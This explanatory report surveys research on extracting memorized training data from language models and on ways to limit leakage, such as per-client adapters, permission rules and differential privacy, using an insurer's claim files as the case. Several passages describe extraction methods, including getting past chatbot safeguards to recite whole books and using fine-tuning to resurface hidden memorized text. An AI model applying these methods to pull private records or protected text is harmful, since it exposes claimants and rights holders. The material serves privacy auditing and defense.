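The standard test for extraction uses tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A researcher takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). The researcher usually sets the model to choose the most probable token at every step, so the result is either yes or no.

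A more informative measure is the probability that the model would produce the continuation in ordinary use, when it chooses tokens partly at random. For a prompt *p* and a continuation *y* of 50 tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of each token, given everything before it:

P(*y* | *p*) = P(*y₁* | *p*) × P(*y₂* | *p*, *y₁*) × … × P(*y₅₀* | *p*, *y₁*, …, *y₄₉*)

The chance that a model produces a given 50-token passage is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so small differences in those probabilities have a large effect. If every token has a probability of 0.98, the whole passage has a 36% chance of appearing, compared with 0.5% if every token has a probability of 0.9.

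The yes-or-no test can miss passages that a model would often output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). One of Meta's Llama models would output a passage from *The Great Gatsby* about once in every seven attempts (a probability of 0.1431), but the test found no extraction because the continuation the model produced differed slightly from the book. Counting just three near-identical continuations, including the exact one, raised the probability to 0.36. For Wikipedia text and OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, counting near matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

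*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) traces this research back to 2021, when Carlini and colleagues extracted sensitive information from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had the model generate a large amount of text, then used membership inference, a statistical test of whether an item was in the training data, to pick out the passages it had probably memorized. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported that memorization increases with model size, the number of times a text is repeated in the training data, and prompt length.

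In a collection of claim files, a model would therefore be most likely to memorize the standard policy wording, which is also the least private text. But a model can memorize text it has seen only once. Al Sahili and colleagues tested the model GPT-Neo on 1,000 passages that each appeared once in its training data, and recovered the exact continuation for about half of them. They took the passages from a benchmark designed for extraction research, so the share for ordinary text is probably lower.

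### Extracting whole books

Commercial chatbots are harder to test than research models, because their makers train them not to recite copyrighted text and may also filter their output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from four commercial chatbots (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They chose most of the books because an open model had already memorized much of their text.

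The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue without supplying any more of the text. They looked for passages in the output that matched the book and appeared in the same order, joined those separated by only a few words, and discarded any with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

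| Model | Near-verbatim recall (%) | Longest near-verbatim passage (words) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while the researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, and the figures mostly come from the most successful runs, so the figures don't show which model carries the greatest risk. As a check, the researchers tried the procedure on a novel published after all four models had been trained, and it failed.

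*Harry Potter* was atypical. Ahmed and colleagues recovered at least 94% of four books from Claude, two of them under copyright, but most of their experiments on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. The models they tested are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The experiments show that a model's weights can hold very long texts, but they are less informative about the risk to a claim file, because copies and quotations of famous novels are all over the internet, whereas a claim file would normally enter a training set once. But a low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, which is longer than many claim files.

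### When a match is evidence of memorization

A long, distinctive passage is unlikely to match by coincidence, but a short match may only mean that the text was easy to predict. Almost any model could complete "We are writing to you about your recent" with "claim". *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match proves nothing until researchers know how often the same procedure succeeds on text the model has never seen.

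As an extreme example, they asked a model to repeat passages. It repeated training data and new text equally well, so its success with training data was not a sign of memorization. They found the same problem in a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

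Their solution is a matched comparison. The researcher collects controls, which are passages of the same kind, format and length that the model cannot have seen. Every passage then goes through the same procedure and receives a score, such as its generation probability. For a suspected passage *s* and N controls, the p-value is:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (N + 1)

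If four of 999 controls score at least as high as *s*, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A researcher who flags only passages with p-values of 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1% of unseen passages on average, provided the controls are comparable. For the insurer, suitable controls might be similar claim files it never sent to the vendor.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written after that data was collected. When they asked for a 10-token continuation, the model produced an exact match for 7.54% of the training passages. It also did so for 1.84% of the newer passages, which is the false-positive rate. Predictable text could therefore explain about 24% of the training matches (1.84/7.54). With 50-token continuations, the model matched only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was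 close to zero, so nearly all of those matches are evidence of memorization.

A model may have trained on a passage even if attempts to extract it fail. It may not have memorized the passage, or a different prompt might reveal it. The model may also give the passage a probability far above that of unseen text but still too low for it ever to appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this last case with *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, using a later novel by the same author as the control. They found evidence that the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

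If the vendor ran thousands of prompts and never recovered a claim file, that would be useful evidence that an outsider using similar prompts is unlikely to obtain one. It would not show that the vendor had kept the files out of training.

### Fine-tuning on customer files

Customer data is most likely to enter a model through fine-tuning, which either changes all of the model's weights (full fine-tuning) or trains an adapter. Adapters are cheaper and very common. In the most popular method, called LoRA, each large table of weights *W₀* stays fixed, and training adds the product of two much smaller tables:

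*W* = *W₀* + α*BA*

The number α sets the strength of the change. If *W₀* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have 16 columns and *A* 16 rows. This shared number is the adapter's rank, which determines its size. With a rank of 16, training would set about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Such a small addition plausibly has little room for copied text, and some experiments support this. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 samples of each model's writing. After full fine-tuning on data that repeated every paper 20 times, the rate of paraphrased plagiarism exceeded 50%. With adapters, it stayed close to zero regardless of model size or how often the papers were repeated.

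Wang and Li, however, let the models write freely, whereas someone looking for a claimant's details would probably prompt the model with part of the file. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) planted medical records in the training data and prompted the models with the text preceding the passage they wanted. Most of their tests simulated three organisations training a shared model without pooling their files. Adapters reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, although the benefit varied between models. Larger models and repeated records still led to more memorization. When the researchers trained on all the data in one place, even the lowest memorization rate they reported was more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

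Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found much higher rates of extraction from adapters. They added email addresses and phone numbers to the training data between one and 50 times each, then prompted the model with the text immediately before each one. In one experiment, with a small Google model called Gemma-2-2B, they used the same 50 items at every level of repetition. The model output none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after 50.

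Other models needed more repetition. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost nothing after ten appearances but 61.7% after 50. VaultGemma-1B revealed 45.8% after 50, even though Google originally trained it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. That protection covered only the original training data, so a vendor could not rely on it for claim files added later.

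Noor and colleagues' training method probably explains part of the difference between their results and Wang and Li's. One training task was to find personal details in a passage and output them, which prepares a model to reveal them later. The researchers also prompted the models specifically for the missing detail. Their results are therefore closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. Ten repetitions is realistic, though, because in a long dispute a claimant's phone number might appear at the bottom of every email in the file.

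Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues studied a case closer to the insurer's in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They trained models with adapters on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write a follow-up plan for each patient. Patients' names appeared in the summaries but never in the plans, so the task did not require learning them. A vendor's training examples would be similar if the files contained medical details that the approved replies left out.

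The models still picked up some of the names. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B the 50 tokens before each name, plus the name's first letter. It completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, but these completions covered only 15 different names in each case. Without the first letter, it made one correct completion before fine-tuning and one afterwards. For models with eight to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names recovered. These results are evidence that the leak is real but small, at least when an attacker uses simple prompts.

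The number of times a name appeared also poorly predicted whether the model would reveal it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's surroundings and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. An adapter with eight times the rank revealed a wider variety of names, but not more names in total. A vendor therefore can't reliably estimate the risk from adapter size or name frequency, and would have to test the trained model.

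### How older data can resurface

Such a test applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Later fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, can make memorized data easier to extract.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching passage longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, with unbroken matches of over 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little. The likely explanation is that the models had seen Woolf's books in their original training, and that fine-tuning on familiar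 text made other memorized text easier to extract.

Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The original model readily reproduced the books, but the version Meta had trained to follow instructions hardly did. Fine-tuning on Murakami restored most of the lost ability, so the instruction training had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

The paper reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this figure counts matches as short as five words, collected from 100 attempts at each passage. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, a length at which chance matches are common. Longer matches are much stronger evidence of memorization. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

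Personal details can return in the same way. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of names and email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and then on unrelated text. The model could then recall 42% of the 100 addresses they tested. Adding an adapter trained on the model's own guesses about other people raised this to 63%. The adapter could not have supplied the answers itself, because it made no difference to a model that had never seen the addresses. The method was much less effective when names and addresses were paired at random, or when the researchers had deliberately tried to make the model forget them. It may therefore work better for an email address that follows a company's usual pattern than for a policy number.

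The insurer therefore could not rely on a clean test in June if the vendor fine-tuned the model again in September. Training on the second dataset could make the earlier claim files easier to recover even if that dataset contained none.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

A duty to delete "all copies" of a file may or may not cover a model that has memorized it. Copyright courts have begun to consider whether memorized text counts as a copy, and they disagree. AI companies have generally argued that it does not. As Liu and colleagues note, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

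A German court rejected that view after GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the text a model outputs and the text memorized in its weights can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

GEMA won a second case in July 2026, against the AI music company Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court treated memorization in the model as an infringement separate from training on the songs, offering the model to the public and generating similar music. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which loses some detail but still contains the work. It ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026) and barred it from generating close imitations of six well-known German songs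 without permission (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*).

A British court had taken the opposite view of an image model in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, and The Freelance describes the two rulings as directly contradictory. The cases involved different kinds of model and different evidence, so the rulings may conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court heard that researchers had recovered training data from models.

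Two American rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, favored the companies on a different question, finding that training a language model on copyrighted books can, within limits, be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in both cases the writers who sued had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Liu and colleagues argue that their results undermine such rulings, because the courts had relied on companies' measures to stop models from reproducing protected text. That is a reasonable challenge, but it is unclear how courts will treat text that appears only after someone has fine-tuned the model.

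None of these cases was about a confidentiality agreement, and copyright protects the wording of a doctor's report, not the diagnosis in it. Still, if the vendor's model reproduced claim files, the insurer could use the German reasoning to argue that the model contained copies and that the duty to delete after 30 days applied to the model. This argument would fail if the model had learned from the files without memorizing their wording.

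### Learning without copying

Much of the value of business records lies in patterns that no single document contains. In Brown's example of the manufacturer's de-identified records, a rival could gain a great deal from knowing which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks later, but would gain little from knowing exactly when a certain machine failed.

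Brown adds that the way a company organises its records can be valuable. A manufacturer's categories for faults, causes and repairs, or an insurer's categories for suspicious claims, may reflect years of experience about which differences matter. Brown calls the spread of such know-how through a shared model a "knowledge leak", although it isn't a leak in the usual sense and a search for copied text would find nothing.

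The adapter experiments show that a model can benefit from training data without noticeably copying it. Wang and Li's adapter-tuned models produced almost no detectable plagiarism, yet they performed nearly as well at the writing task as fully fine-tuned models. Noor and colleagues found that signs of a training item's influence on a model were a poor guide to whether anyone could extract that item. One membership-inference score was barely better than chance at predicting which training items would be extracted.

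Text that a model generates can also pass on what the model has learned, even when the text seems unrelated. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any numbers that might refer to the preference and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on the two models having the same or closely matched starting points, and it generally disappeared when their base models differed.

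An AI vendor could create similar conditions unintentionally. It might fine-tune a model on claim files, use that model to write thousands of fictional letters, delete both the files and the model, and then train a replacement from the same base on the letters. Even if the letters contained no real claimant's details, the replacement could still acquire some of the first model's tendencies, such as classifying back injury claims as doubtful. Cloud and colleagues showed that general traits can spread this way, but their result is weaker evidence that a particular person's diagnosis could.

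The insurer's clause forbids training on the claim files, so the vendor would break it by running the training job, even if the model never repeated a name or sentence from any file. Testing the model for leaks can therefore expose some breaches, but a model that passes may still have been trained on the files.

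## Can a model be trained so that limits on its data still hold?

The insurer could lift its ban on training and let the vendor fine-tune a model on the claim files, provided that only the insurer's staff use it, or that nobody can learn a claimant's details from it. To honour such limits, the vendor can keep each client's data in a separate part of the model, which it can switch off or delete. It can also train in a way that caps how much any one record affects the model. Separation controls fairly well who benefits from the data. A cap protects single records well, but it protects a client with many related records much less.

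### Matching users to documents

Most companies keep a list of who may open each document. Fine-tuning does not enforce these lists, so a model trained on restricted documents may reveal their contents to anyone who uses it, even if only in paraphrase. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person has permission to read every document in its training set. Their similar rule for retrieval limits an assistant to documents that everyone in the exchange may read.

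Suppose Alice may read documents A, B and C, Charlie may read A and B, and Bob may read B and D. A model for Alice and Charlie can train on A and B. If Bob uses it too, it can train only on B.

These permissions form a graph, with people on one side, documents on the other, and a line wherever a person may read a document. The rule allows any group in which a line joins every person to every document, called a biclique. The number of lines in the group, which is the number of people times the number of documents, roughly indicates how useful the model would be.

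| Training documents | Permitted users | Lines in the biclique |
|---|---|---:|
| A, B and C | Alice | 3 |
| A and B | Alice and Charlie | 4 |
| B | Alice, Charlie and Bob | 3 |
| B and D | Bob | 2 |

The more employees share a model, the fewer documents it can usually be trained on, because all of them must be allowed to read every document. A separate model for each employee could be trained on everything that employee is allowed to read, but this would cost far too much. A single model for the whole company could be trained only on documents open to everyone, which may exclude most of what makes the company's work distinctive.

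If an administrator names the users, software can scan the permission lists and keep the documents that all of them may read. If not, it can search for the biclique with the most lines, but this problem is NP-complete, so exact methods can be very slow on large collections. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct permission list, the software collects every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the most lines. In the example, starting from document A's list gives the best answer, Alice and Charlie with A and B. The shortcut suits companies in which a few groups control access to most documents. Microsoft offers a version of it in Copilot Tuning, which lets large companies fine-tune models on their own data.

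The rule's advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the model has memorized or on catching a leak in its output. A filter can look for policy numbers, but it can't tell whether an answer to Bob came from a document Bob isn't allowed to read. Permissions can change after training, however. If Charlie loses access to document A, Charlie must also lose access to the model. Bhatt and colleagues leave handling these changes to future work.

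The rule also restricts who can receive the output. A claimant has no right to read other claimants' files, so the drafting service could not use a model fine-tuned on those files to write to claimants. Bhatt and colleagues would have the system use a general-purpose public model instead, which would remove the main reason for fine-tuning on claim files. The insurer could make an exception for letters that an adjuster reviews, but it would then rely on the adjuster to notice a leak.

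### One adapter per client

A vendor that serves several insurers can train a separate adapter on each insurer's claim files. When an adjuster sends a request, the vendor's software loads only the adapter for that adjuster's company. Other clients' prompts can't extract the company's claim files, because those prompts never reach the weights trained on them. If the company's contract ends, the vendor can delete the adapter along with the files.

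*Permissioned LLMs* (2025) tests this design with adapters for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five datasets, each covering three to ten domains. Software outside the model identifies the user and chooses the adapter, so the model doesn't control access. This works only if users can't tamper with their credentials. On short factual questions from ten domains, accuracy was up to about 50 percentage points higher with the right adapter than with another domain's adapter.

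Some users need several domains at once, such as a claims manager who works for two of the insurer's subsidiaries. The software could activate the adapters at once or merge them into one, but they interfere with each other. With two domains on the same questions, Llama's accuracy advantage was 20 percentage points when both adapters were active and 18 when they were merged. Training a new adapter on the data from both domains raised it to 59 points, but this approach requires an adapter for every combination of domains that some user needs. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, although a real company would probably need far fewer.

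Better merging might avoid this interference. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular explanation, that adapters interfere because they change the model's weights in overlapping directions. It compared ordinary averaging with a method designed to preserve each adapter's direction and found no consistent difference. However, the merged models answered fewer than 2% of the test questions correctly, so the comparison had little chance of detecting an improvement.

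The two papers also interpret the same privacy measure in opposite ways. Both use membership inference to test how well documents from the active adapter's domain can be distinguished from those of other domains, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Permissioned LLMs* reports scores close to 1 on most datasets as confirmation that switching adapters changes which data the model draws on. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report about 0.65 and take it as a sign that their method provides no strong privacy guarantee. A high score is a privacy concern only if the vendor plans to share the adapter with people who may not read its training data.

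*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, a system that uses a secret key to select the adapter. Requests with the right key go to an adapter with full knowledge of the dataset, while all others go to a defended adapter, from which personal details are much harder to extract. The two adapters and the component that chooses between them add 0.79% to 1.34% to the number of weights. But the defended adapter also learns from the private data, so requests without the key can still reach weights that the data has influenced. A vendor that has promised one insurer that no other client will benefit from its files would be safer sending other clients to the unchanged base model.

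Even when clients' data is completely separated, each client may still need to limit what its own staff can see. For example, an adjuster allowed to open only car claims could use the insurer's adapter to extract details from injury claims. To prevent this, the insurer would have to apply Bhatt and colleagues' rule to its own staff, or keep the restricted details out of training and supply them by retrieval, where software can check permissions at each request.

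### Separate experts in one model

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of separate adapters to much larger components, so that organisations can contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Its system, FlexOlmo, is a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

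Normally, a developer trains the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo instead builds the model in stages.

1. The developer trains a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each data owner copies part of the public model to make its own expert, and trains the copy on its private data alongside the original. The original stays fixed, which gives every owner's expert a common partner and helps the experts work together later.
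3. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text its expert handles. The list starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents.
4. The developer combines the experts and their lists in one model without seeing the private data.

When the model processes a token, represented by a list of numbers *x*, the router gives each expert *i* a score *rᵢ(x)*. In the full model it chooses the four highest-scoring experts out of eight and combines their outputs *Mᵢ(x)*:

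*y* = Σ softmax(*r(x)*)*ᵢ* *Mᵢ(x)*

The softmax function turns the scores into weights, so experts with higher scores have more influence on the output *y*.

To withdraw an owner's data, the developer removes the expert trained on it and that expert's entry in the router. No other expert learned from the data, so this removes the data's influence without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

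One optional step slightly weakens this guarantee. After combining the experts, the developer can tune the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's private data. Choosing those documents requires examining the private data, so the router could retain a faint trace of it after the owner's expert is removed. Skipping the step lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

Shi and colleagues tested the full model on 31 tasks, with seven experts trained on data such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. It scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. The paper's headline figure is a 41% relative improvement, but the increase from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24%. In a smaller experiment with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An unrestricted model scored 46.3 when trained with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 when trained on the same amount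 of data, which took twice the computing. Separation therefore lowered quality moderately compared with unrestricted training on the same amount of data. The "private" datasets were stand-ins, many of them publicly available, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well experts trained on real company records would combine.

The experts can also leak their training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, gave the models the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The public model was not trained on the dataset, but 0.1% of the documents could still be extracted from it, presumably because some were predictable. The extraction rate was 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert included.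 For 10,000 claim files, a rate of 0.7% would mean 70 files. Shi and colleagues consider this acceptable for some owners, but recommend that owners of private or sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

FlexOlmo would suit a large group of insurers better than a single one. Each owner trained its expert on 50 billion tokens, or nearly 40 billion words, far more text than most insurers' claim files are likely to contain. An owner that contributes an expert must also trust the developer to delete every copy on request, since anyone who keeps the weights can keep using what the expert learned.

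### Training one model to respect permissions

More detailed permissions require more separate components, so some researchers instead train or steer one shared model to give different answers to different users. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues) adds subtle signals about the user to each query and trains the model to reveal sensitive information only when those signals show that the user is authorised. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) describes training a model to reason about a user's permissions before it answers.

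Other methods alter the model's internal calculations as it writes, without changing its weights. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from a model's general abilities. That is a fair objection to dividing up a model already trained on mixed data, but adapters and FlexOlmo avoid the problem by separating the data before training.

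Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PERMIT* that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its internal numbers in a few consistent directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the shift. Their method learns these directions and adjusts the model's internal numbers along them according to the user's permission level.

Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on about 16,000 medical-system documents, with four job roles and four permission levels for each role. Between 0.0% and 2.5% of the answers revealed restricted information. At the highest rate, a service that wrote 1,000 letters a day would reveal restricted information in 25 of them. The test counted only matching text, so it would have missed a paraphrase such as "the claimant's nerve condition" for multiple sclerosis. The model also had the relevant documents in its context, so the results are only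 indirect evidence about restricted information in its weights.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, criticise steering and filtering more generally, because the model keeps the underlying capability and some prompts may still activate it. Their alternative limits the calculations that the model can perform for each request. They rebuild selected tables of weights as a sum of small components and use only the first *g* of them:

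*W(g)* = *b₁a₁* + *b₂a₂* + … + *b_g a_g*

Lowering *g* makes the model weaker, and the operator can restore its full abilities by raising *g* again. This restricts the model more firmly than instructing it to hold back. However, the design doesn't assign one insurer's files to particular components, so it is better suited to limiting what a model can do than whose data it uses.

All methods that rely on a shared model's learned behaviour are soft mechanisms in Baracaldo's sense, since they work only some of the time. They may reduce accidental disclosures among colleagues, but separate adapters are a better choice for claim files from competing insurers, because the restricted data never enters the weights that the other client uses.

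### Differential privacy

Separation does not help when a vendor wants one shared model to learn from every client. The vendor then needs to limit what the model can reveal about any single record. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does this by limiting how much including or excluding a record can affect the likely results of training.

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training method *T* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

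Pr[*T(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e^ε* × Pr[*T(D′)* ∈ *S*] + δ

The results are random because the method deliberately adds noise. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how far the probabilities can differ, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. δ (delta) allows for cases in which that limit fails, and developers usually make it tiny.

If ε is 2, for example, *e^ε* is about 7.4. Suppose a test would flag a certain claim file 1% of the time if the vendor had not trained on it. If the vendor did train on it, the test can flag the file at most about 7.4% of the time. This holds for every possible test, including future ones, even if the vendor publishes the weights. Later fine-tuning on unrelated text can't weaken the bound, so any resurfacing of the kind Liu and colleagues found must stay within what ε and δ allow.

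### How private training works

The standard method, called DP-SGD, modifies ordinary training. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each example, a list of small changes to the weights that would help the model predict that example. It then averages the gradients over a batch of examples and uses the average to adjust the weights. An unusual claim file can have a very large gradient and so a large effect on the model.

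DP-SGD limits and hides that effect by changing each training step.

1. The software chooses a batch at random, so that nobody can be sure which examples are in it.
2. It calculates a separate gradient *gᵢ* for every example and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit *C*. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the batch size *B*.
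4. It updates the weights and records how much of the privacy budget the step has used.

In symbols, clipping and noise work as follows:

clipped *gᵢ* = *gᵢ* × min(1, *C* / length of *gᵢ*)

average = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / *B*

If *C* is 1, the software divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. No example can then contribute more than 1 to the sum, and the noise obscures whether any one example contributed. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, because their gradients point in similar directions and the noise has no consistent direction.

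The privacy budget covers the whole training run. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the software has to calculate the total privacy loss across all the steps. It can count a smaller loss per step when batches are chosen at random, since an example affects only the steps in which it appears. If the total would exceed the promised ε, the developer must add more noise, train for fewer steps or choose a different batch size.

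### What privacy cost VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, from scratch. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model of its kind when it was released. Google trained it in 100,000 steps on batches averaging about 518,000 examples, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Large batches help because they spread the same noise over more examples.

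Google ran the standard extraction test on roughly a million samples of the training data and found no exact or near matches, although every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

Differential privacy considerably reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The factual-accuracy scores, which estimate the percentage of a model's statements that are correct, come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

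| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may have other causes, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. The large drop on trivia is expected with differential privacy, since a fact that appears in only a few documents looks much like a private detail. Trivia might not matter for a model that drafts letters, but a letter that misstates a policy's terms could be costly.

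VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or nearly 800 words, rather than a whole document. A 4,000-word claim file would fill five or six sequences. If a sequence appears more than once, each appearance counts as a separate record. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though most sources repeated documents fewer than three times.

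### Clients with many related records

The bound weakens quickly when several records reveal the same information. If removing one record changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most *e^ε*, removing *k* records can change it by up to *e^(kε)*. The allowance δ also grows. With an ε of 2, a passage that appears in seven records has a combined ε of 14, which raises the permitted factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

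Suppose the insurer has sent 100 files about the same staged-accident ring, all describing the method its adjusters use to detect the fraud. With an ε of 2 per file, the combined ε is 200, and the permitted factor has 87 digits. The model may reveal much less than this worst-case limit allows, but a limit that loose gives the insurer no meaningful guarantee that its method is protected. Differential privacy for single records is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common, which may be what the insurer wants to keep from its competitors.

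The vendor could protect all 100 files with a total ε of 2 by setting ε at 0.02 per file, but this requires far more noise. A more direct solution is to treat the client as the unit of privacy. The software combines the gradients from all of a client's files, clips the result once, and adds enough noise to hide the client's entire contribution.

Client-level privacy is hard to provide because a vendor has far fewer clients than files. If a vendor had 200 insurers with 100 files each and used all the data in one step, record-level privacy would spread the noise over 20,000 clipped gradients, but client-level privacy would spread the same noise over only 200. The noise could then be 100 times greater relative to the average gradient. The vendor would have to find many more clients, accept a larger ε or accept a model that learns less. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting large groups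 of related business records in this way makes models too poor for practical use, but they give no measurements.

Client-level privacy makes no sense for an adapter trained only on the insurer's files, because the adapter would have to turn out almost the same whether or not the insurer had supplied any data. It could then hardly learn the insurer's house style. The vendor could instead treat each claimant as the unit of privacy. This would let the adapter learn how the insurer writes while limiting what an adjuster could extract about any one person. The vendor would have to group every file that concerns the same claimant, but a family or a road accident can link several claimants.

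### Private fine-tuning and guarantees against extraction

A vendor would normally apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning, since it rents or downloads a base model that someone else has already trained. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the base model may already have memorized personal details. That risk affects the insurer only if its files were in the original training data. Otherwise, the insurer needs differential privacy during fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues' tests on VaultGemma showed that a base model trained with differential privacy doesn't protect the data later used to fine-tune it.

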